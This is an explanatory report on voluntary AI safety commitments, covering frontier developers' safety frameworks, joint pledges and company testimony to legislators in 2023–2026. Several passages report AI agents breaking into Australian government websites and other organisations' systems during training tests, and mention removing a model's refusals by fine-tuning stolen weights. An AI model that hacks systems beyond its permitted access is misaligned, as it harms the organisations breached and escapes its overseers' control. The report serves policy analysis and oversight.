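# Voluntary AI safety commitments: how companies explain them to legislators, and whether they distinguish one developer from another

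## What is a voluntary AI safety commitment, and where did the practice come from?

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI company's public promise about its own conduct, which no law requires it to make or keep. The promises discussed here concern severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or acting in damaging ways that nobody intended. Most come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. A company typically promises to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, protect the model's files from theft, or delay release until certain protections work. The practice took its present form in 2023.

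### Pledges, frameworks and statements

People use the word "commitment" for several different things. A joint pledge is a short list of promises that several companies sign together, usually at a government's invitation. A safety framework is one company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it does about the results. A commitment can also be a single statement by an executive or spokesperson in a press release, interview or hearing.

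All of these appear in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release for a pledge that sixteen companies signed at an AI summit in Seoul. It summarises the pledge, announces that each signatory will publish a framework, and quotes a series of executives. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said the company had made it a priority to implement rigorous policies, test its models extensively and work with outside experts. His statement may well be true, but it contains no threshold or date, and an outsider could not say what would count as breaking it.

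A joint pledge can at most separate companies that signed from those that didn't, because every signatory signs the same text. Each company writes its own framework, so two frameworks can differ in what they count as dangerous and what they require in response. If commitments distinguish developers at all, they do so through the frameworks and what companies do under them.

### How a framework works: the case of biological weapons

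The core of a framework is a commitment that, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the company will not go on until stated protections are in place. Anthropic (2026) calls this a conditional or "if-then" commitment. Help with making biological weapons is a good example to follow through each part of a framework, because it appears in most frameworks and Anthropic's wording from 2023 and 2025 is unusually explicit, though the company has since replaced both versions.

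A framework starts with a risk and an explanation of how the harm would happen. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the biological risk in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already. METR worries that a model could make that expertise widely available, for instance by walking a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail.

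A capability threshold is the level of ability in a model that triggers stronger protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets two thresholds for such weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain the weapons and use them. The higher one concerns help to states' weapons programmes. "Significantly help" needs a point of comparison, since a model that repeats what any search engine finds adds little danger. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Anthropic's comparison, which is between what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model and what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. In both cases the attacker has funding, up to a year, and no specialist knowledge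 at the start.

The company then needs a test. It can't let people try to build a weapon, so it uses indirect tests. METR's December 2025 edition of the same comparison describes several. Biologists write long questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts. In "uplift trials", researchers measure how much a model helps novices. Anthropic also tested how far its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

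A commercial model will also refuse many of these questions, and a refusal is little evidence of what the model can do. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its policy, assumed that anyone who stole a model could almost certainly remove the refusals by further training, for less than 1% of the original training cost. The threshold therefore applies to what the model can do without its refusals.

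How often a company tests also matters, because a model can cross a threshold between tests. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) and also every three months. It planned to design the tests to trigger at a level of ability somewhat below the one it was worried about.

Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic switched on the stronger protections under this rule in May 2025, as a precaution. It reports that its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that even an extensive laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination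 in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's more recent testing, the company now treats several Claude models as able to give this kind of help.

The protections, or safeguards, are of two kinds, and METR's proposal explains why a company needs both. The first kind stops users from getting the help, through the model's refusals and the company's monitoring and restrictions on use. The second protects the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the first kind. METR argued that a developer should not deploy a model, even to its own staff, if it can't prevent misuse. If it can't prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and build no further models with such abilities until its security is sufficient.

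Anthropic grouped its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", which it modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. For the lower threshold, the 2025 policy calls for level 3, which combines defences against misuse that hold up under persistent attempts with security strong enough to stop thieves without state backing. In practice, the defences against misuse were classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

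Anthropic and OpenAI have real checks on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether its safeguards suffice, but the people who apply them work for the company or sit on its governing bodies, and outsiders have no vote. Anthropic's 2023 policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure the company carries out its commitments and reports every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing the company's directors. If a model overshot a threshold during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights and convene a group including its chief executive and head of information security to consider deleting them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the company's account of how each harm could come about.

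The report comes last. It is most often a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Since 2026 Anthropic has also promised a wider "Risk Report" every three to six months, with review by outside experts in certain circumstances. Outsiders learn most of what they know about the tests, the safeguards and the decision from these reports.

### Where the practice came from

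The White House pledge came before the frameworks. In July 2023 seven companies accepted a list of eight commitments; the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), went through them one by one. The text itself, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has the companies promise to

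- test models for dangers by attacking them as an adversary would ("red-teaming"), with staff and with outside experts;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders;
- reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
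- prioritise research on harms to society such as bias;
- build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

The list is broader than the frameworks that followed, but it is much weaker in one respect, because none of its eight promises commits a company to withholding a model that does badly in testing. The promises about particular models also covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not apply to the products people were using that summer. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The White House announcement *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies, including Nvidia,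 IBM and Palantir, joined in September.

METR, then called ARC Evals, tried to fill in the missing plan for what to do after a bad test result. Its proposal asked a developer to settle five things: the limits beyond which continuing would be unsafe, the protections needed below those limits, the evaluations that would catch warning signs, the response if protections fell behind (including a pause), and how outsiders could check whether the developer was doing all this. METR published the proposal on 26 September 2023. The first example, Anthropic's policy, had taken effect a week earlier, on 19 September. METR had been advising companies while it developed the idea, and Anthropic thanked it for substantial help and also credited the researcher Paul Christiano.

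OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic says this happened "within a few months". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) supports a looser claim, that both companies published within eight months of Anthropic, before the Seoul pledge of 21 May 2024.

Three companies already had a framework when sixteen pledged in Seoul to publish one by the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and must explain how the company will stay below them. If a company cannot keep the risk below the thresholds,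 it promises not to develop or deploy the model. The signatories also reaffirmed a list of existing good practices that repeats the eight White House commitments nearly word for word.

On paper, the Seoul commitments required more than the Washington ones, but they left much to each company's discretion. Each company chooses its own thresholds and may define them by the model's abilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models, so it can comply by stating that they don't. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks, two of them from companies outside the original sixteen (Nvidia and Magic, a developer of coding models).

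The people behind the idea were fairly open about their aims. Looking back, Anthropic says it hoped that making a launch depend on a safeguard would push its staff to build the safeguard. It also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform legislation. METR expected outsiders to compare and criticise the frameworks. It also expected regulators to draw on the experience, though they would probably require more than developers had required of themselves.

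Anthropic says the first hope came true at least in part, because it built better classifiers to meet its own standard. There is outside support for an effect on the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Imitation was part of the plan, and the more companies adopted frameworks, the less having one could distinguish any of them.

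### What "voluntary" does and does not mean

"Voluntary" means that the company wrote the promise and can rewrite it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required changes to be approved by the board, after consultation with the trust, and published in the policy document before they took effect. These rules made changes visible but didn't prevent them, and the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The Seoul signatories also kept the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

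Some of the flexibility in these commitments dates from METR's original proposal, which included what amounts to a competitor clause, a provision that lets a developer continue when its rivals do. A company could invoke it only if it judged the risk from others unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, and it would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR did not offer voluntary commitments as a replacement for law. It expected them to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", and it revised that passage a month after publication because readers worried the wording could suggest METR thought otherwise.

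Voluntary commitments can lead to legally binding obligations. In 2023, Anthropic committed to writing its safety terms into contracts with the firms that distribute its models, which would make those terms enforceable. Legislatures can also make the practice mandatory, as California has done with a statute that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

A company can still face legal action over what it says about a voluntary commitment. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce, and the commission has used it for years against companies that broke their own published privacy promises. Securities law prohibits material misstatements that mislead investors, and a witness who knowingly lies to a congressional committee risks prosecution. But a promise such as "We will pause if the risk becomes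 too great" is much harder to prove false than a statement such as "We tested this model for biological risks before release," which is already true or false when the company makes it. A company that meant its promise at the time and later changed its policy openly has probably not lied.

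## How do companies explain their safety measures to legislators?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his May 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by describing the company's structure rather than a safety framework or joint pledge, neither of which he could cite at the time (Altman, 2023, *Testimony of Sam Altman Before the U.S. Senate*). He said that a nonprofit controlled the business, legal limits capped the profits of investors and staff, and most of the directors were independent and held no shares. He added that he thought regulation was essential.

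Sam Altman's written answers to the senators' follow-up questions are more informative. In OpenAI's *Sam Altman's Senate Questions for the Record* (2023), Senator Kennedy asked for a list of the tests OpenAI runs for dangerous capabilities. Altman sent him the GPT-4 system card, citing pages 4 to 20 for the tests and pages 21 to 25 for OpenAI's response to the results. Anyone could check his description against the document. Altman also saw a role for voluntary commitments on testing until new laws took full effect. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe.

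In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned the same subcommittee of "extraordinarily grave threats" to the United States. The phrase appears in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of how companies describe AI as a race between countries. Senators can learn from such a warning why safeguards matter, but not how to judge any company's safeguards.

These were two of six hearings on AI that the subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) counts 21 witnesses across the six. At the last hearing, in September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal recalled that Altman had assured him, at a meeting in his office, of "safeguards, red teams, all kinds of guardrails" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). Blumenthal now thought that AI companies were cutting corners. He may have been right, but the assurance, as he remembered it,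 was too general for anyone to show that OpenAI had broken it.

OpenAI was a little more specific in a letter to five senators the same year, which NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* describes. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote of "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process". He also repeated OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years.

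By 2026 lawmakers were asking about particular models and incidents. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff on their new models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). In August, after both companies announced that their test models had hacked other organisations, Rep. Greg Casar and other House members asked the Speaker to arrange hearings "without delay". In October, a city council and a foreign parliament publicly questioned the companies on consecutive days.

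### New York, 5 October 2026

The New York City Council was considering ten AI bills when it called five developers to testify. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them. Meta also attended. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend despite a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

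Menin asked the four witnesses, who were under oath, to promise that their companies would not release any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. According to Diario Libre's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026), the companies defended their safety systems but avoided committing unequivocally not to deploy models that fail an independent evaluation. The table shows what the newspaper reports from each witness. The report is in Spanish, so the quotations are translations and may not match the witnesses' original English.

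| Company and witness | Promised | Described | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Morgan Dwyer, head of policy development and operations | Not to release models that OpenAI doesn't consider safe; to delay releases again if necessary | Evaluations with third parties and with the US and UK governments; past delays to strengthen safeguards | Whether a failed outside evaluation would stop a release |
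| Anthropic: Logan Graham, head of the team that tests its models for severe risks | Nothing about release | Four years of work on quantifying risks; published reports on how likely certain threats are; independent evaluation as one of the most important parts of the process | What Anthropic does if an independent evaluator finds a serious problem |
| Google: Alice Friend, director of AI and emerging technology policy | Nothing about release | Frameworks for detecting dangerous capabilities | What Google does once it detects one |
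| Meta: Shane Cahill, AI policy director for legislation | Nothing about release | A "multi-layered" safety system | What the layers are |

Diario Libre explicitly links only Dwyer's answer to the request for a promise. The remarks it reports from Graham, Friend and Cahill are mostly about whether anyone can put a number on the risk. The three may have said more about releases than the newspaper printed.

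Dwyer's answer leaves the decision with OpenAI, though it sounds close to what Menin wanted. Dwyer promised that OpenAI would not release a model it considers unsafe. Menin wanted a failed test to prevent release even if OpenAI's staff disagreed with the result. A company could keep Dwyer's promise and still release a model that every outside evaluator had failed.

There are decent reasons to refuse the pledge as Menin worded it. It's unclear what "failing" means for many of these tests. A model that does very well on a test of bioweapons knowledge may have crossed a capability threshold, but releasing it may still be reasonable once the company adds the safeguards its safety framework calls for. The pledge would also let any outsider with a badly designed test block a release. Evaluators themselves acknowledge the limits of their results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model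 is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to make sure that the results tell us much beyond the settings tested. But NPR also reports that outside evaluators deal with the companies from a weak position and face potential conflicts of interest, which is a good argument for using evaluators the company has not chosen.

A company could still make a narrower promise. It could name an outside body that it does not control, agree with that body on which tests count, and commit not to release a model that fails them until the body is satisfied. No witness offers anything like this in the published accounts of the hearing.

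Menin also asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst case. Dwyer said she didn't know and that it made no difference whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) also reports her saying that companies should not train models without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Menin called the response "flippant at best". Friend said the science is not rigorous enough to support precise probabilities for certain catastrophes. She is probably right, and a figure of 10% would have given the council little to act on. A better follow-up question would have been who judges whether the case for training a model is strong enough, which Dwyer was not reported as saying.

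Dwyer acknowledged that voluntary commitments and self-regulation are not enough to ensure AI is safe, and said OpenAI supports specific regulation of frontier models. OpenAI had joined five other companies in signing a voluntary accord at the White House in late September. Graham said Anthropic welcomes "smart regulation" and that state and local governments have a part in it. Friend preferred a "comprehensive" federal framework, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

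Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that the representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also said they supported third-party evaluators. A company can welcome outside evaluators, publish what they find and still keep the final say over a release, so this support doesn't necessarily mean the companies agree with Menin, although a council member could easily hear it that way.

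### Sydney, 6 October 2026

The next day Kwon appeared before an Australian parliamentary committee because OpenAI's agents had broken into Australian government websites, including a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. He began by apologising. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the agents got in on 18 June, that OpenAI learnt of it in August, and that it told the government on 10 September by e-mailing a publicly available address.

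Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before disclosing the hacks, and he called its response "not good enough". In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he says the company had been trying to find "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". By his account, OpenAI was still working out how to handle disclosure when it needed to tell the Australian government that OpenAI had broken into the government's systems. He said the company would now notify those affected at once, even with partial information, and would support mandatory disclosure because a law would set "clear expectations".

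Much of Kwon's evidence was specific. He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He credited this with a faster warning to New South Wales, which heard about another hack within 48 hours. He also said the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment, meaning whether models do what people intend, had risen to a "low double-digit percentage", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

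The Australian committee got more checkable answers than the New York council did, probably because it asked about something that had already happened. Kwon had to account for an e-mail and a date. Much of the questioning in New York was about the probability of a catastrophe, which a witness can discuss at length without describing anything the company does.

### Four kinds of statement and how to check them

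Most of this testimony consists of statements about what a company does, what it will do, how it compares with others, or what the law should require. Witnesses often combine these. For example, Dwyer's remark that OpenAI has delayed releases and will do so again is both a factual claim about the past and a promise.

A legislator can ask which model the witness means, when the test took place, who ran it and where the results are. The page numbers Altman gave in 2023 are still a good example of an answer. Outsiders can sometimes confirm a claim. The New South Wales government knows when it heard from OpenAI, and the US and British governments could tell the council which OpenAI models they tested and how long they had. Claims about a company's internal work are harder to check, and its staff may be the best witnesses. After Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic considered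 some unreleased models too dangerous to release, Casar wrote that the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. One of the New York bills would give whistleblowers part of any fine a company pays after they report it.

Legislators can't verify a company's promise about its future conduct on the day a witness makes it, but they can check whether it appears in the company's published policy and, if it doesn't, ask the company to add it. The wording also matters. A company that says "We should not train such models" could train one and say it still holds that principle. Kwon's promise to notify victims immediately is much better worded, because the next late notification will break it.

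A figure is useful to legislators only if the witness defines it. In his 2024 letter, Kwon promised 20% of computing resources for "safety-related research" over several years, and in Sydney he spoke of a low double-digit percentage for alignment. The second figure might be lower than the first, or it might cover a narrower activity. To judge whether OpenAI had kept its word, a legislator would need to know what each percentage covers, what total it is a share of, and over what period.

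The published accounts of the New York hearing contain hardly any explicit comparisons between companies. In 2023 Altman had instead described work the companies shared, telling senators that standardised tests for dangerous capabilities were an active focus at Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as at OpenAI. Orr's evidence implied a comparison that favoured Anthropic over OpenAI. That may be fair, but each company had searched its own records by its own methods. The committee could ask both companies for their search terms, the period covered and the types of incident their searches would miss, or have one outside team examine both sets of records. Written policies are easier to compare because anyone can put two frameworks side by side, as METR has done.

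Legislators learn almost nothing about what a company thinks the law should require from its support for "regulation" in general. Those considering a bill can ask which of the ten bills the company supports as drafted, which amendments it has requested, directly or through a trade association, and whether Friend's federal framework would add to New York's rules or replace them. They can also check older testimony. OpenAI told the Senate in 2023 that it supported licensing for future models, and Dwyer could have told the council whether it still does. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which legislators can at least compare with its testimony.

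### What an accurate explanation covers

A company can explain its safety measures truthfully and still leave out the information a legislator needs to hold the company to them. To give a useful explanation, it has to answer seven questions.

1. Which risk is the measure for? "Safety" can mean that a model won't help with a biological weapon, or that it won't hack a hospital on its own initiative. A measure against one may do nothing about the other.
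2. What triggers it? This could be a test result, an incident or a date. If the trigger is an executive's judgement, the witness should say so.
3. Which safeguard follows? Cahill's layers might be filters, monitoring, limits on who gets access, or something else.
4. Who decides whether the model has reached the trigger and whether the safeguard is good enough? The answer should be a post or a committee, together with anyone who can overrule it.
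5. Who checks? It matters whether the company chose and pays them, what they can see, and whether they can publish without its permission.
6. How can the company change the policy? Someone has to approve a change, and the company may or may not have to announce it beforehand. A company that can weaken a rule in the middle of a test has much less of a rule.
7. What follows a breach? Sometimes the honest answer is that nothing does, apart from embarrassment.

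OpenAI's letter to the New York council, which CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* quotes, shows how much a reasonable-sounding sentence can leave out. After saying that it tests its models, strengthens security and monitors for failures, the company wrote: "In practice, this can mean pausing training to strengthen safeguards." OpenAI had in fact paused training, so the sentence is accurate as far as it goes. But "can mean" commits the company to nothing. A version that answered all seven questions might read as follows, with details invented for the illustration:

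> A model might break into other people's computers while we are training it. If our monitors show that a model has reached any system outside its test environment without permission, we will stop that training run within an hour. We will not restart it until we have closed the route the model used and an outside team has tried and failed to get the same model out again. Our head of security decides when to stop a run, and the board's safety committee decides when to restart it. A testing body chosen by the government will read our logs and publish its findings every three months. We can change this policy only with 60 days' public notice, and no change will apply to a run we have already stopped. If we break the policy, we will tell the council and everyone affected within 72 hours, and we will keep the run stopped until the testing body agrees we can continue.

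This version is longer and duller than the original. It would also be much easier to break, which may be partly why companies rarely write to legislators this way. Its details give people something specific to object to, such as an hour being too slow or a quarterly report coming too late. A company with a weaker policy could answer all seven questions just as accurately. It could write, "No outsider checks this, and our chief executive can change it tomorrow," which would be a good explanation of a poor safeguard.

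Legislators will often get better answers if they put the seven questions in writing. A policy director speaking from memory has an excuse for being vague, but a company with two weeks to reply can attach the documents, as Altman did for Kennedy.

### Informing lawmakers and influencing them

A charitable reading of this testimony is that companies are telling legislators things they need to know, and several points support it. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not e-mailed the agency. Some of the testimony was awkward for the company giving it, such as Dwyer's admission about self-regulation. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its recent pause in training.

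Critics think the companies mainly want to shape the rules or delay them. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols, shortly before the midterm elections and their expected stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers, such as military uses of AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* objects that Amodei's testimony presents AI as a race to manage severe risks before adversaries can exploit them, which makes speeding up seem the natural conclusion and regulation look like a handicap.

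Both readings can be true of the same witness. A company that already pays for extensive testing has a commercial reason to want a law that makes its rivals pay too, and the law might still be a good one. Companies also risk less than it seems by admitting that self-regulation falls short. President Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and Congress has been inactive, so a company that calls for federal regulation is unlikely to get it soon. Endorsing one of the bills before the New York council would be a more serious step, because the council might pass it. KSAT reports that the company representatives "expressed openness to some of the Council's suggestions", which falls short of an endorsement.

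## Why might officials take these commitments for standard practice?

A New York council member who heard four companies describe their controls, layers and evaluators could reasonably have concluded that every serious AI developer does these things. Six days earlier, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives had signed a one-page joint pledge on the same subjects. The pledge could give the same impression, but signing it proves little about what a company does.

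### The White House accord

The pledge's full title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered the federal government to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives who signed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. The other five were chief executives: Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, which mainly designs the chips that other companies train their models on.

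The accord has each company take four steps, which ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around hacking, biology and chemical threats, and that keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
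3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the controls too.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord doesn't define an independent auditor, and companies can keep the audit reports to themselves. If an auditor finds a serious problem, the board committee has to make sure the company fixes it, but the accord doesn't specify how or by when. Unlike a safety framework, it has no capability thresholds, and none of its four steps expressly requires a company to hold back a model. A company could take all four steps without publishing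 a framework.

Supporters see this looseness as an advantage. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the accord can adapt as the technology changes, and that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break their public promises. The promise to hire an auditor is probably specific enough for the commission to enforce, but the promise of "robust" controls may not be.

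According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps "in some form" or had previously committed to them. It's easy to misremember this as "these companies already do this", but the sentence covers only some of the steps, doesn't identify the companies that were taking them, and groups earlier promises with existing practices.

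The White House's timetable is a better guide to what signing meant. On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, members of its AI task force met the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies were to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they would "aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. Some may already have had all this in place, but the White House gave all six the same dates, so an official reading its statement could not tell which companies were starting from nothing.

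### How the impression could form

There is almost no direct evidence of what officials believe about safety frameworks, so the explanations below are inferences from what companies and officials say in public.

Signing together is probably the strongest influence. Officials who read only a joint pledge see identical promises from every company, usually made on the same day. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have now signed the White House pledge of 2023, the Seoul pledge of 2024 and the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump said after the latest signing that there was "a lot of commonality" among the technology leaders. Zuckerberg wrote in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed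 to controls and audits. Whether that is true depends on who counts as a major lab. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, although both companies had signed in Seoul. This doesn't show that either company is less careful, since they may not have had the chance to sign.

The companies also use the same vocabulary, and officials pick it up. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters about "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review" hours before the White House released the accord, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The following week Meta's witness in New York described a "multi-layered" safety system, and he may or may not have meant the accord's four layers. The term "external evaluator" is also vague. A company could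 truthfully use it for a government institute that studies a model for two months or for a contractor who spends an afternoon with it.

Summaries add to the impression of standard practice because they usually leave out the differences between policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for example, focuses on what the companies' frameworks share. This is a sensible way to explain a new kind of document, and an aide with an hour to brief a senator will probably read a summary like it before a dozen separate policies. The aide may then remember that the companies set thresholds but forget that each company chose its own.

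Some companies have a motive to say that their rivals now do what they do. Anthropic wanted rivals to copy its policy, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did. It has a fairly good claim to have influenced them, but making that claim also suggests to officials that its policy is now ordinary. A company with a weaker policy benefits from the same impression, because officials are less likely to ask why it does less. At the White House, Huang said that developers were "moving together as one" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is describing real agreement or using a more careful rival's reputation.

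Finally, legislators mostly hear from companies that have safety commitments to describe. The four developers that testified in New York had all signed the accord. Musk had signed it too, but his AI company stayed away, so the council heard nothing about its safeguards. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race", the witnesses came from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power (pictured with Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). OpenAI and Microsoft, the two that develop AI models, had signed the 2023 and Seoul pledges. Two hearings are a small sample, but a developer that has adopted no commitments has little reason to volunteer for questions about safety, and an American committee is unlikely to hear from a foreign developer at all.

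### What officials have said

Trump and Johnson favour self-policing. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and when a reporter asked why anyone should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Johnson promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. Two weeks earlier he had said he preferred a "partnership" with the companies (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). Duball reports that he also gave a reason for not legislating: advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. This is a decent argument against writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one against requiring an outside audit, since an auditor can change the tests as models change.

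Others in the administration made similar statements. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster" and that Representative Yvette Clarke complained of "more promises made and broken in secret". Senator Brian Schatz doubted that companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves when they could maximise the value of their shares instead.

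Two other Democratic senators have suggested that voluntary audits are not enough, mainly through what they want the law to require. Maria Cantwell wants developers to withhold the models her plan covers until an independent audit confirms that they meet federal standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). John Hickenlooper wants to require third-party evaluation and set "clear rules of the road to hold AI companies accountable", according to an Associated Press report that WFTV carried in November.

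Republicans in Congress are divided over the president's approach. Senator Josh Hawley wants mandatory testing before release. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a Democratic safety bill on the day of the accord but is working on one of his own. Senator Thom Tillis suggested asking the industry which "self-imposed regs" it could operate under, with some form of certification. This would be easier if the companies' existing rules were fairly similar.

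Officials may regard the commitments as standard practice whether they support or oppose self-regulation. A senator might believe that every developer takes the accord's four steps and still want a law, because the steps are too weak or a company could abandon them. Schatz said his question was not about any individual chief executive or board. He was asking about the pressure on companies in general, and a critic who reasons this way can overlook differences between developers as easily as a supporter can. Senator Andy Kim came closer to drawing a distinction when, according to Roll Call, he mentioned steps that "some companies" had taken to address the risks.

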